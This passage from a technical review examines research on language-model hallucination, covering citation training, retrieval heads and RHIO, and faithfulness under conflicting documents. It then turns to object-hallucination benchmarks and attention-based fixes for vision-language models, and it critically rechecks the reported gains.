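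The reported average gain of 25.13% is also relative, and corresponds to about 11.9 points. It is the average of three gains: 8.0%, 20.4% and 47.0%. The 47.0% gain is on StrategyQA and is measured against a method that scored 39.6, which is not the best competing method in the table. Against the best one, the StrategyQA gain is 35% and the average is about 21%.

Citation scores were low after the warm-up, but skipping it lowered the third-round score on ASQA from 80.0 to 62.4. Dropping the preference step lowered it more, to 57.0.

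START's reward uses the same support-judging model that later scores its citations, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model accepts. Human ratings ease this concern somewhat, since annotators judged 76.2% of START's statements fully supported, against 68.5% of ChatGPT's, but they read only 30 answers from each system. As in FRONT, better citations did not bring better coverage on ELI5, where the share of reference claims included in the answers fell from 11.9% after the warm-up to 9.6% after round three.

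### Later work on citation

FRONT and START are now mainly of historical interest because they compared Llama-2 models with GPT-3.5. The ALCE benchmark lasted longer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found nine studies that had reused it and only one other benchmark that anyone had used more than once.

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) carries on FRONT's idea of quoting first by training a model to copy fragments of the documents directly into its answer. The copied words serve as the evidence, so the model needs no separate citation step. Answers with more copying contained fewer hallucinations. With only 365 training examples, the method improved results by 12.2% to 24.5% on FaithEval, a test of whether models keep to the supplied text.

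Long inputs remain difficult. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on inputs of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long book. Their training raised its score for writing with citations from 3.1 to 5.3 out of 100, a relative gain of 70% that still left the score very low.

### Retrieval heads

RHIO starts from a finding about what happens inside a model when it uses a document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. As the model wrote its answer, they recorded where each attention head placed the most weight. They counted a token as copied by a head if the head's most heavily weighted token lay in the needle and was the same as the token the model was writing. This gives each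 head a score:

retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all needle tokens

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is at least 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of the heads in each model they studied qualified.

To test whether these heads matter, they masked (switched off) some of them. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park. With the retrieval heads masked, the model answered with the Golden Gate Bridge instead, a fluent answer with no basis in the text. Masking the same number of other heads had much less effect. Masking retrieval heads made little difference when a model answered directly from memory.

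Huang and colleagues repeated the test with paragraph-length answers, which have to combine several documents. The table shows the percentage of each model's sentences that the documents supported:

| Model | No masking | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 other heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 80.1 | 35.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 80.1 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 86.4 | 51.5 | 88.2 |

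This is good evidence that faithful answers depend on these heads, though it does not show that ordinary hallucinations come from their failure. In the smallest model, 100 heads are about a tenth of the total, roughly twice the share that Wu and colleagues would call retrieval heads. *ReDeEP* (2024) found that when models hallucinated, copying heads had sometimes missed the relevant text, but more often the model lost what the heads had found as it went on writing. Other layers, which store much of the model's parametric knowledge, also added too much of it.

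### How RHIO trains a model

RHIO uses examples of both faithful and unfaithful answers to teach a model the difference. To produce the unfaithful ones, it masks the model's top 100 retrieval heads and lets the model answer. Swapping a name or a relation in a good answer would be easy, but the results can be incoherent and cover few of the mistakes that models make. Huang and colleagues sorted errors by hand and found a similar mix in masked and normal models. The most common error was an answer that was partly faithful and partly invented.

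They made 5,677 unfaithful answers in this way for each of two models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The faithful answers came from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. RHIO puts a "positive" control token before each faithful answer and a "negative" one before each unfaithful answer, and trains the model on both:

L = −log p(faithful answer | positive token, question, documents) − log p(unfaithful answer | negative token, question, documents)

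The model thus learns to write badly on request. RHIO uses this ability when it answers a real question, through a technique called contrastive decoding. At each step it computes one set of scores with the positive token in place (z⁺) and another with the negative token (z⁻), then combines them:

P(next token) = softmax{[(1 + α) z⁺ − α z⁻] / T}

T is the temperature, and α, set at 0.2, controls the strength of the contrast. The formula favours tokens that score better in the faithful mode than in the unfaithful one, and changes nothing if both sets of scores agree.

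Suppose a document describes a cat's green eyes, and the model has only two candidates for the next word. With invented scores and T = 1:

| Next word | z⁺ | z⁻ | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 × 2.0 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2 | 62% | 71% |
| yellow | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3 | 38% | 29% |

The unfaithful mode prefers "yellow", so the formula shifts probability towards "green". The price is a second prediction for every token.

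### GroundBench and the results

Huang and colleagues assembled GroundBench from five existing sets of questions with long answers: ELI5-WebGPT, ExpertQA, HAGRID, CLAPNQ and QuoteSum. They chose or adapted the material so that the documents always contain enough information to answer each question. A model called MiniCheck checks whether the documents support each sentence of an answer, and the faithfulness score is the percentage of sentences that are supported.

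*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a score that penalizes only contradictions. A system with no documents scored 0.978, higher than any system with documents, because there was nothing for it to contradict. GroundBench avoids this problem by requiring sources to support the answer.

| Average faithfulness | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
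| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.98 | 74.40 |
| Control-token training | 80.03 | 80.42 |
| Control-token training and contrastive decoding (RHIO) | 82.35 | 83.77 |

RHIO's reported gains of 12.84% and 12.59% are relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and each equals 9.37 points. Most of that came from the training and the rest from the decoding. Unfaithful answers made by masking heads worked better than those made by swapping names or by asking the model to hallucinate. A model also learned more from its own errors than from the other model's. Masking 100 heads gave better results than masking 50 or 150.

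The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.33, level with the smaller RHIO model and 1.44 points behind the larger one. These scores don't show how RHIO would compare with the models of 2026. Human annotators found almost no difference in faithfulness, judging 87.5% of the larger RHIO model's statements fully supported, against 86.5% for GPT-4o. They rated GPT-4o's answers as more complete, at 4.2 out of 5 against 3.8.

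RHIO seems to gain some of its faithfulness by leaving out content. On ELI5-WebGPT, the smaller model covered 47.9% of the reference claims with ordinary fine-tuning and 42.1% with RHIO. A model can score well on faithfulness by omitting whatever it cannot support, even if the reader needs it. On CLAPNQ and QuoteSum, however, the measures of overall quality rose slightly.

Ma and Okazaki partly tested the idea on newer models. They call RHIO the closest earlier work but do not compare scores with it. Their method, RetMask, uses DPO to make a model prefer its normal answers to those it writes with retrieval heads masked. On a set of long-input tasks, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 46.4 to 48.7. Masking other heads instead raised it to 47.2, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads. On Qwen3-8B, random masking did slightly better than RetMask at the longest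 input length. They attribute the weaker result to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads, which lets the remaining heads compensate.

In *CoDA*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) address the same problem without retraining. They found that hallucinated and factual tokens diverge in the middle and later layers, where knowledge stored in the model's parameters can override accurate documents. Their method strengthens the signal from the documents as the model writes.

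### When the document is wrong

A model trained to follow its documents will also follow wrong ones. RHIO's experiments do not test this problem, because GroundBench supplies suitable documents and would give full marks to an answer that repeated a false document. Some methods even train models to follow false text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses mostly documents that contradict the model's stored knowledge, to stop it from relying on memory.

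Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, found a further cost. They gave models documents that conflicted with their parametric knowledge and counted two kinds of error. In an over-confidence error, the model sticks to its memory and ignores the document. In an incorrect-match error, it abandons its memory but takes the wrong thing from the document. These are the error rates for an unmodified model and for two kinds of existing remedy:

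| Method | Over-confidence, MuSiQue | Over-confidence, SQuAD | Incorrect match, MuSiQue | Incorrect match, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.6% | 16.4% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Prompts that stress the document | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| Altered decoding | 7.3% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 16.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 6.65% fewer errors of the first kind and 6.42% more of the second. Their detailed figures swap the two numbers and give them in percentage points. Either way, the remedies mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the suppression of parametric knowledge, which a model also needs to understand what it reads.

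Their own method, FaithfulRAG, still uses the model's internal knowledge. The model first generates statements about the question from that knowledge, and the system finds the parts of the documents closest to those statements. The model drafts an answer from these parts, checks whether it is reliable and complete, and brings in more of the documents if it is not. With Llama-3.1-8B, FaithfulRAG scored 86.3% on SQuAD, against 77.0% for the best competing method. It reduced the two kinds of error by 6.8 and 1.6 points. The comparison did not include RHIO. FaithfulRAG's extra steps also add computation.

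FaithfulRAG does not settle the objection either, because its tests appear to count the altered document's version as the right answer. Without documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 11.2% on both MuSiQue and SQuAD, as expected if the "correct" answers contradict what the model learned in training. The experiments therefore measure how well a model answers from a document that contradicts its training, not whether it should trust that document.

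Whether a model should follow the documents it is given depends on who chose them. A hospital that has checked its guidelines will want a model to follow a revised drug dose over the old one in its memory. A model that follows documents from the open web in the same way repeats their mistakes. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), five models gave worse answers to health questions when the search supplied the most contradictory documents instead of the most relevant ones. FRONT's quotations would let a reader trace such an error to its source, but neither FRONT nor RHIO trains a model to report that its sources disagree.

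### Choosing better evidence

Two papers that Liu co-wrote deal with the quality of the evidence. The medical knowledge-tuning paper, by Haochun Wang, Sendong Zhao and colleagues, appeared in a journal in 2025, but its preprint dates from September 2023, two months before the hallucination survey, so it is not strictly a follow-up. The model identifies the medical entity and attribute that a question concerns, such as a disease and its treatment, then answers from the entry that the system retrieves from a structured Chinese medical knowledge base. The researchers reported more accurate answers than with ordinary instruction training. But good medical sources do not always help. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar whose library had a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries. Adding retrieved passages still lowered answer scores slightly, by 0.01 for a model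 with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The designers kept retrieval for safety, local detail and the ability to trace an answer.

RU22Fact (2024), by Yirong Zeng, Xiao Ding and colleagues, presents a dataset of about 16,000 claims in several languages about the Russia–Ukraine war, a subject on which sources often conflict. Each claim comes with evidence and a reference explanation. To check a claim, a language model searches the web for evidence and summarizes what it finds, and a second system uses the summary to give a verdict and an explanation. Evidence prepared this way improved the verdicts. But if the language model makes an error in the summary, it can mislead the second system even when the original web pages were right.

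## Reducing false descriptions of images

A vision-language model can depart from the picture it is asked about, just as a model using retrieval-augmented generation can depart from the supplied documents. Several SCIR papers deal with the problem with pictures, and Liu co-wrote those on CAI and CAST.

### How a model names an object that is not there

A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a connecting network converts them into a form that the language model can process along with the question. The model's answer draws on both the image and the word patterns it learned in training, so it can mention an object that is not in the image, an error called object hallucination. For example, if training descriptions of dining tables usually mention chairs, a table in the picture makes "chair" a likely next word, even if the picture has no chairs.

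Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found this pattern in four early models. They used COCO, a collection of labelled photographs that also supplied much of the models' training data. Between 42% and 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most common in COCO. In pictures containing a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. The researchers did not retrain a model on different data, so these results show only a correlation.

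They also found that an existing score, CHAIR, was unstable. One version of CHAIR measures the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. For a model named LLaVA, it rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when the request changed from "a short caption" to "a brief description". Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways:

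- at random
- from the objects most common in the whole collection ("popular")
- from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture ("adversarial")

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. LLaVA said "yes" at least 95% of the time and answered only 51% to 54% of the questions correctly. Its F1 scores of 67 to 69 were only slightly above the 66.7 that a model gets by always saying "yes".

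### When a false description comes first

In POPE, a model answers each question separately. In a conversation, its input also includes its earlier answers, which may contain errors. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such an error misleads a model on a question that can be answered from the image.

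Their test, MMHalSnowball, has 4,973 questions. For each one, ChatGPT wrote a detailed but partly false description of the image, and the researchers presented it to the model being tested as its own earlier reply. In one example, the image shows a small yellow and black bird on a grey rock beside dark water. The description gets these details right but adds a tree in the background. The user then asks whether there is a tree in the image, and the correct answer is "no".

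The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the question came alone and after three kinds of earlier exchange:

| Model | Question alone | False description | Accurate description | Irrelevant exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 15.0 | 89.3 | 65.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 37.1 | 5.8 | 67.7 | 35.1 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 2.6 | 93.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4V | 60.5 | 52.0 | not reported | not reported |

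The reported drop of "at least 31%" in open models is in percentage points. MiniGPT-4 had the smallest drop, but still lost about 85% of its correct answers. The figure depends on an instruction to answer in a word or phrase. Without that instruction, MiniGPT-4's drop was 20.5 points. The length of the conversation cannot explain the result, because an irrelevant exchange did little harm. The models seem to rely on the text more than the picture, which helps them when the text is right. GPT-4V, a commercial model from OpenAI, was much less affected and sometimes corrected the false description.

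Invented objects like the tree misled models most. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 81.7% of questions about them when asked in isolation, but only 1.1% after the planted description. ChatGPT's descriptions may differ from the errors models really make, but Zhong and colleagues also ran a smaller preliminary test with the models' own false descriptions. The models repeated the earlier error in more than 59% of their answers to questions they could answer correctly in isolation.

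### Residual Visual Decoding

The remedy, Residual Visual Decoding (RVD), has the model look at the question again without the earlier conversation. It is related to the contrastive decoding used in RHIO, but it averages two sets of scores where RHIO subtracts one from the other:

P(next token) = softmax[α × z(image, question) + (1 − α) × z(image, conversation, question)]

Here z stands for the model's token scores given the material in brackets. A fixed α would make the model ignore earlier turns even when the user refers to them, so RVD sets α afresh for each token:

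α = min(β × τ, 1)

τ measures how far the model's prediction from the image and question differs from its prediction from the question alone. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for completely different ones. If seeing the image changes the answer a lot, the question is probably about the image, and α rises. β is a setting, normally 2.

Suppose that, without the image, the model gives "yes" a probability of 67% for the tree question. With these invented scores, τ is about 0.35 and α about 0.7:

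| Answer | Score with the conversation | Score without it | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 × 0.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.9 | 88% | 18% |
| no | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 2.4 | 12% | 82% |

The method needs no training, but it adds two predictions to every token.

The reported mitigation of "more than 24%" is a reduction in the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that change to the planted falsehood. RVD lowered this rate from 78.2% to 53.5% for LLaVA-1.5, and by 28 and 47 points for two other models. Telling LLaVA-1.5 to answer from the image did not help. Even with RVD, LLaVA-1.5 answered only 32.8% of questions correctly after a false description, less than half its score without one. The gain was also smaller for invented objects, so the tree example makes the method look more effective than it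 was.

Raising β to 3 increased LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 41.3%, but its score on a test of recalling a number from earlier in the conversation fell from 91.5% to 87.4%.

### CAI and CAST: borrowing the attention of a caption

In *CAI*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that LLaVA-1.5 described one picture accurately when asked for a caption but mentioned a non-existent helmet when asked a different question about it. Across 1,000 COCO images, about 66% of its attention heads put more weight on the image when the model was asked for a caption.

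CAI tries to reproduce this state for other questions. It first runs the model on 1,000 images, each with an ordinary question and with a caption request. For each head, it trains a small classifier to tell from the head's output which kind of request the model received. During this step it blocks the head's view of the text, so that the classifier has to rely on how the head handles the image. CAI keeps the 100 heads whose classifiers are most accurate, out of 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5. For each one it computes a shift vector S, the average output for caption requests minus the average output for ordinary questions. When a user asks a question, CAI changes the output O of each chosen head:

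new output = O + αS

α, the strength of the change, is 1.5. S is the same for every picture, so it contains no information about the one in question. It can only change how later layers use what the model has already seen.

CAI raised accuracy on POPE's three settings by an average of 5.1 points across three models. Subtracting part of the vector lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, which supports the idea that the vector's direction matters. LLaVA-1.5 took 36.0 milliseconds per token on its own, 36.5 with CAI, and 96.8 with visual contrastive decoding, a rival method that compares predictions from the original image and a distorted copy. Most of the work CAI adds is in the preparation, which developers must repeat for each model.

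*CAST* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the later version of CAI. It has the same twelve authors, the same formula and the same POPE scores for the three original models, and it adds newer models and further checks. In one check, computing a new shift vector for each image and question took 1.8 times as long as using the fixed vector and gave slightly lower accuracy.

Their headline result, an average 6.03% reduction in hallucination across five models and five benchmarks, is hard to interpret because it pools several different measures. They chose the strength and the number of heads by trying different values on POPE itself. Most settings close to the chosen one scored within about a point of it, but using 75 heads instead of 100 cut the gain on adversarial questions from 5.3 points to 1.8.

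### CLAIM: carrying English attention into other languages

Vision-language models hallucinate more when the question is not in English. In *CLAIM*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much weight LLaVA-1.5 put on the part of an image containing the relevant object. In the model's middle layers, this weight was about 32% lower for other languages than for English.

CLAIM uses almost the same procedure as CAI, but changes the language instead of the request. The researchers showed each model 1,000 images with the question "What is it in the image?" in English and in another language. They chose the heads that best distinguished the two languages and computed the average difference in those heads' output. Adding this difference when the model is asked a non-English question makes those heads behave more as they do in English.

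These are LLaVA-1.5's accuracies on POPE's random questions, translated from English:

| Language | Unmodified | With CLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Spanish | 63.0% | 87.3% |
| Russian | 72.3% | 87.5% |
| Portuguese | 79.0% | 85.4% |
| Bulgarian | 72.2% | 80.5% |

The score in English was 88.5%, so CLAIM closed most of the gap in every language except Bulgarian, where it closed about half. The reported average gain of 13.56% on POPE seems to be a relative increase. On the COCO questions, the two main models gained about 10 percentage points on average.

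A shift vector computed from Chinese raised LLaVA-1.5's Spanish score to 86.7%, almost as high as the Spanish vector did. Much of the correction therefore seems to be shared by several languages. Since the correction is computed in advance, it adds almost no delay. Ye and colleagues warn that pulling other languages towards English could reinforce an English-centred view of images. POPE would not detect this, because its questions are about everyday objects whose names are easy to translate.

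### FCCT and IRI: tracing and strengthening object information

CAI and CLAIM choose heads by how well their outputs distinguish two kinds of input. A head can do this well without helping the model recognize objects. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, test more directly which parts of a model matter. Their procedure, FCCT (fine-grained cross-modal causal tracing), runs the model three times on a question about an object that is in the image:

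1. With the original image, it records the probability of "yes" (P_clean).
2. With random noise added to the image, it records the lower probability (P_corrupted).
3. With the noisy image again, it replaces one internal output with its value from the original run and records the new probability (P_patched).

The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that the replacement restores:

RR = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

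If the three probabilities are 90%, 30% and 75%, RR is 0.75. The researchers repeated this on 500 images for each layer, three kinds of component and seven groups of tokens. In the middle layers, the attention output had a strong effect at the last token of the prompt, where the model seems to combine the object in the question with the matching part of the image. The feed-forward networks, which process each token after the attention step, built up information about the object in stages across the layers.

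Their correction method, IRI (intermediate representation injection), copies the last token's output from the three layers with the highest recovery rates and adds it to later layers:

new output at layer l = a_l + λ × Σ_k (RR_k × a_k)

a_l is the original output at layer l, k runs over the chosen earlier layers, and λ sets the strength. IRI does this separately for attention and feed-forward outputs, then rescales the result to its original size. It adds about as little delay as CAI, though someone must first do the tracing.

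On adversarial POPE questions, IRI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 85.2%. When the researchers applied it only to the first ten layers, accuracy fell slightly below that of the unmodified model, which fits the tracing results. Other parts of the design mattered less. Accuracy was 84.4% without the recovery-rate weights, and about 85% when the researchers changed only the attention outputs or only the feed-forward outputs. Because FCCT traces only objects that are present in the image, it helps explain how a model recognizes them but not why it describes objects that are absent.

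### Narrow tests and older models

The gains from CAST and IRI are smaller on newer models. These are average accuracies on POPE:

| Model | Unmodified | CAST | IRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 83.1% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 83.1% | 88.7% | 88.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.4% | 89.0% | not tested |

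Newer models already make fewer mistakes on POPE, so there is less to correct. The benefit was larger in free captions, where CAST reduced the share of Qwen2-VL's captions that mentioned an absent object from 24.8% to 15.6%. Even Qwen2.5-VL is small and dates from early 2025, so these results are not strong evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

The caption results for the older models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, need checking. For each model, the papers on CAST and IRI report the same values on all eight CHAIR-related measures, including caption length. Two different methods are unlikely to produce exactly the same results, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

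POPE covers only a small part of the errors a description can contain. A model can correctly report a car but get its colour, position or number wrong. *H-POPE* (2024) calls POPE's errors "coarse-grained" and extends the test to objects' attributes. On HallusionBench, a more demanding test, CAST raised LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy only from 46.0% to 46.8%. Researchers still rely on POPE. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it along with 9,000 similar questions about another set of labelled photographs.

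CAI, CAST, CLAIM and IRI all change a model's internal outputs, so outsiders cannot apply them to a commercial model they can reach only through a website or API. RVD needs only the token scores, but many commercial services do not provide these in full.

The term "training-free" also needs qualifying. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, separates methods that fit additional classifiers from those that use a model as it is or only calibrate it on examples. By that standard, CAI, CAST and CLAIM involve some training, although they do not change the model's own weights.

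The evidence for these methods comes mainly from the people who designed them. The papers on CAI, CAST, CLAIM and FCCT have the same two lead authors, Qiming Li and Zekai Ye. In CAST's comparison with other teams' methods on POPE, CAST averages 87.5% accuracy on LLaVA-1.5, only slightly above the 87.4% of its closest competitor, ICT.
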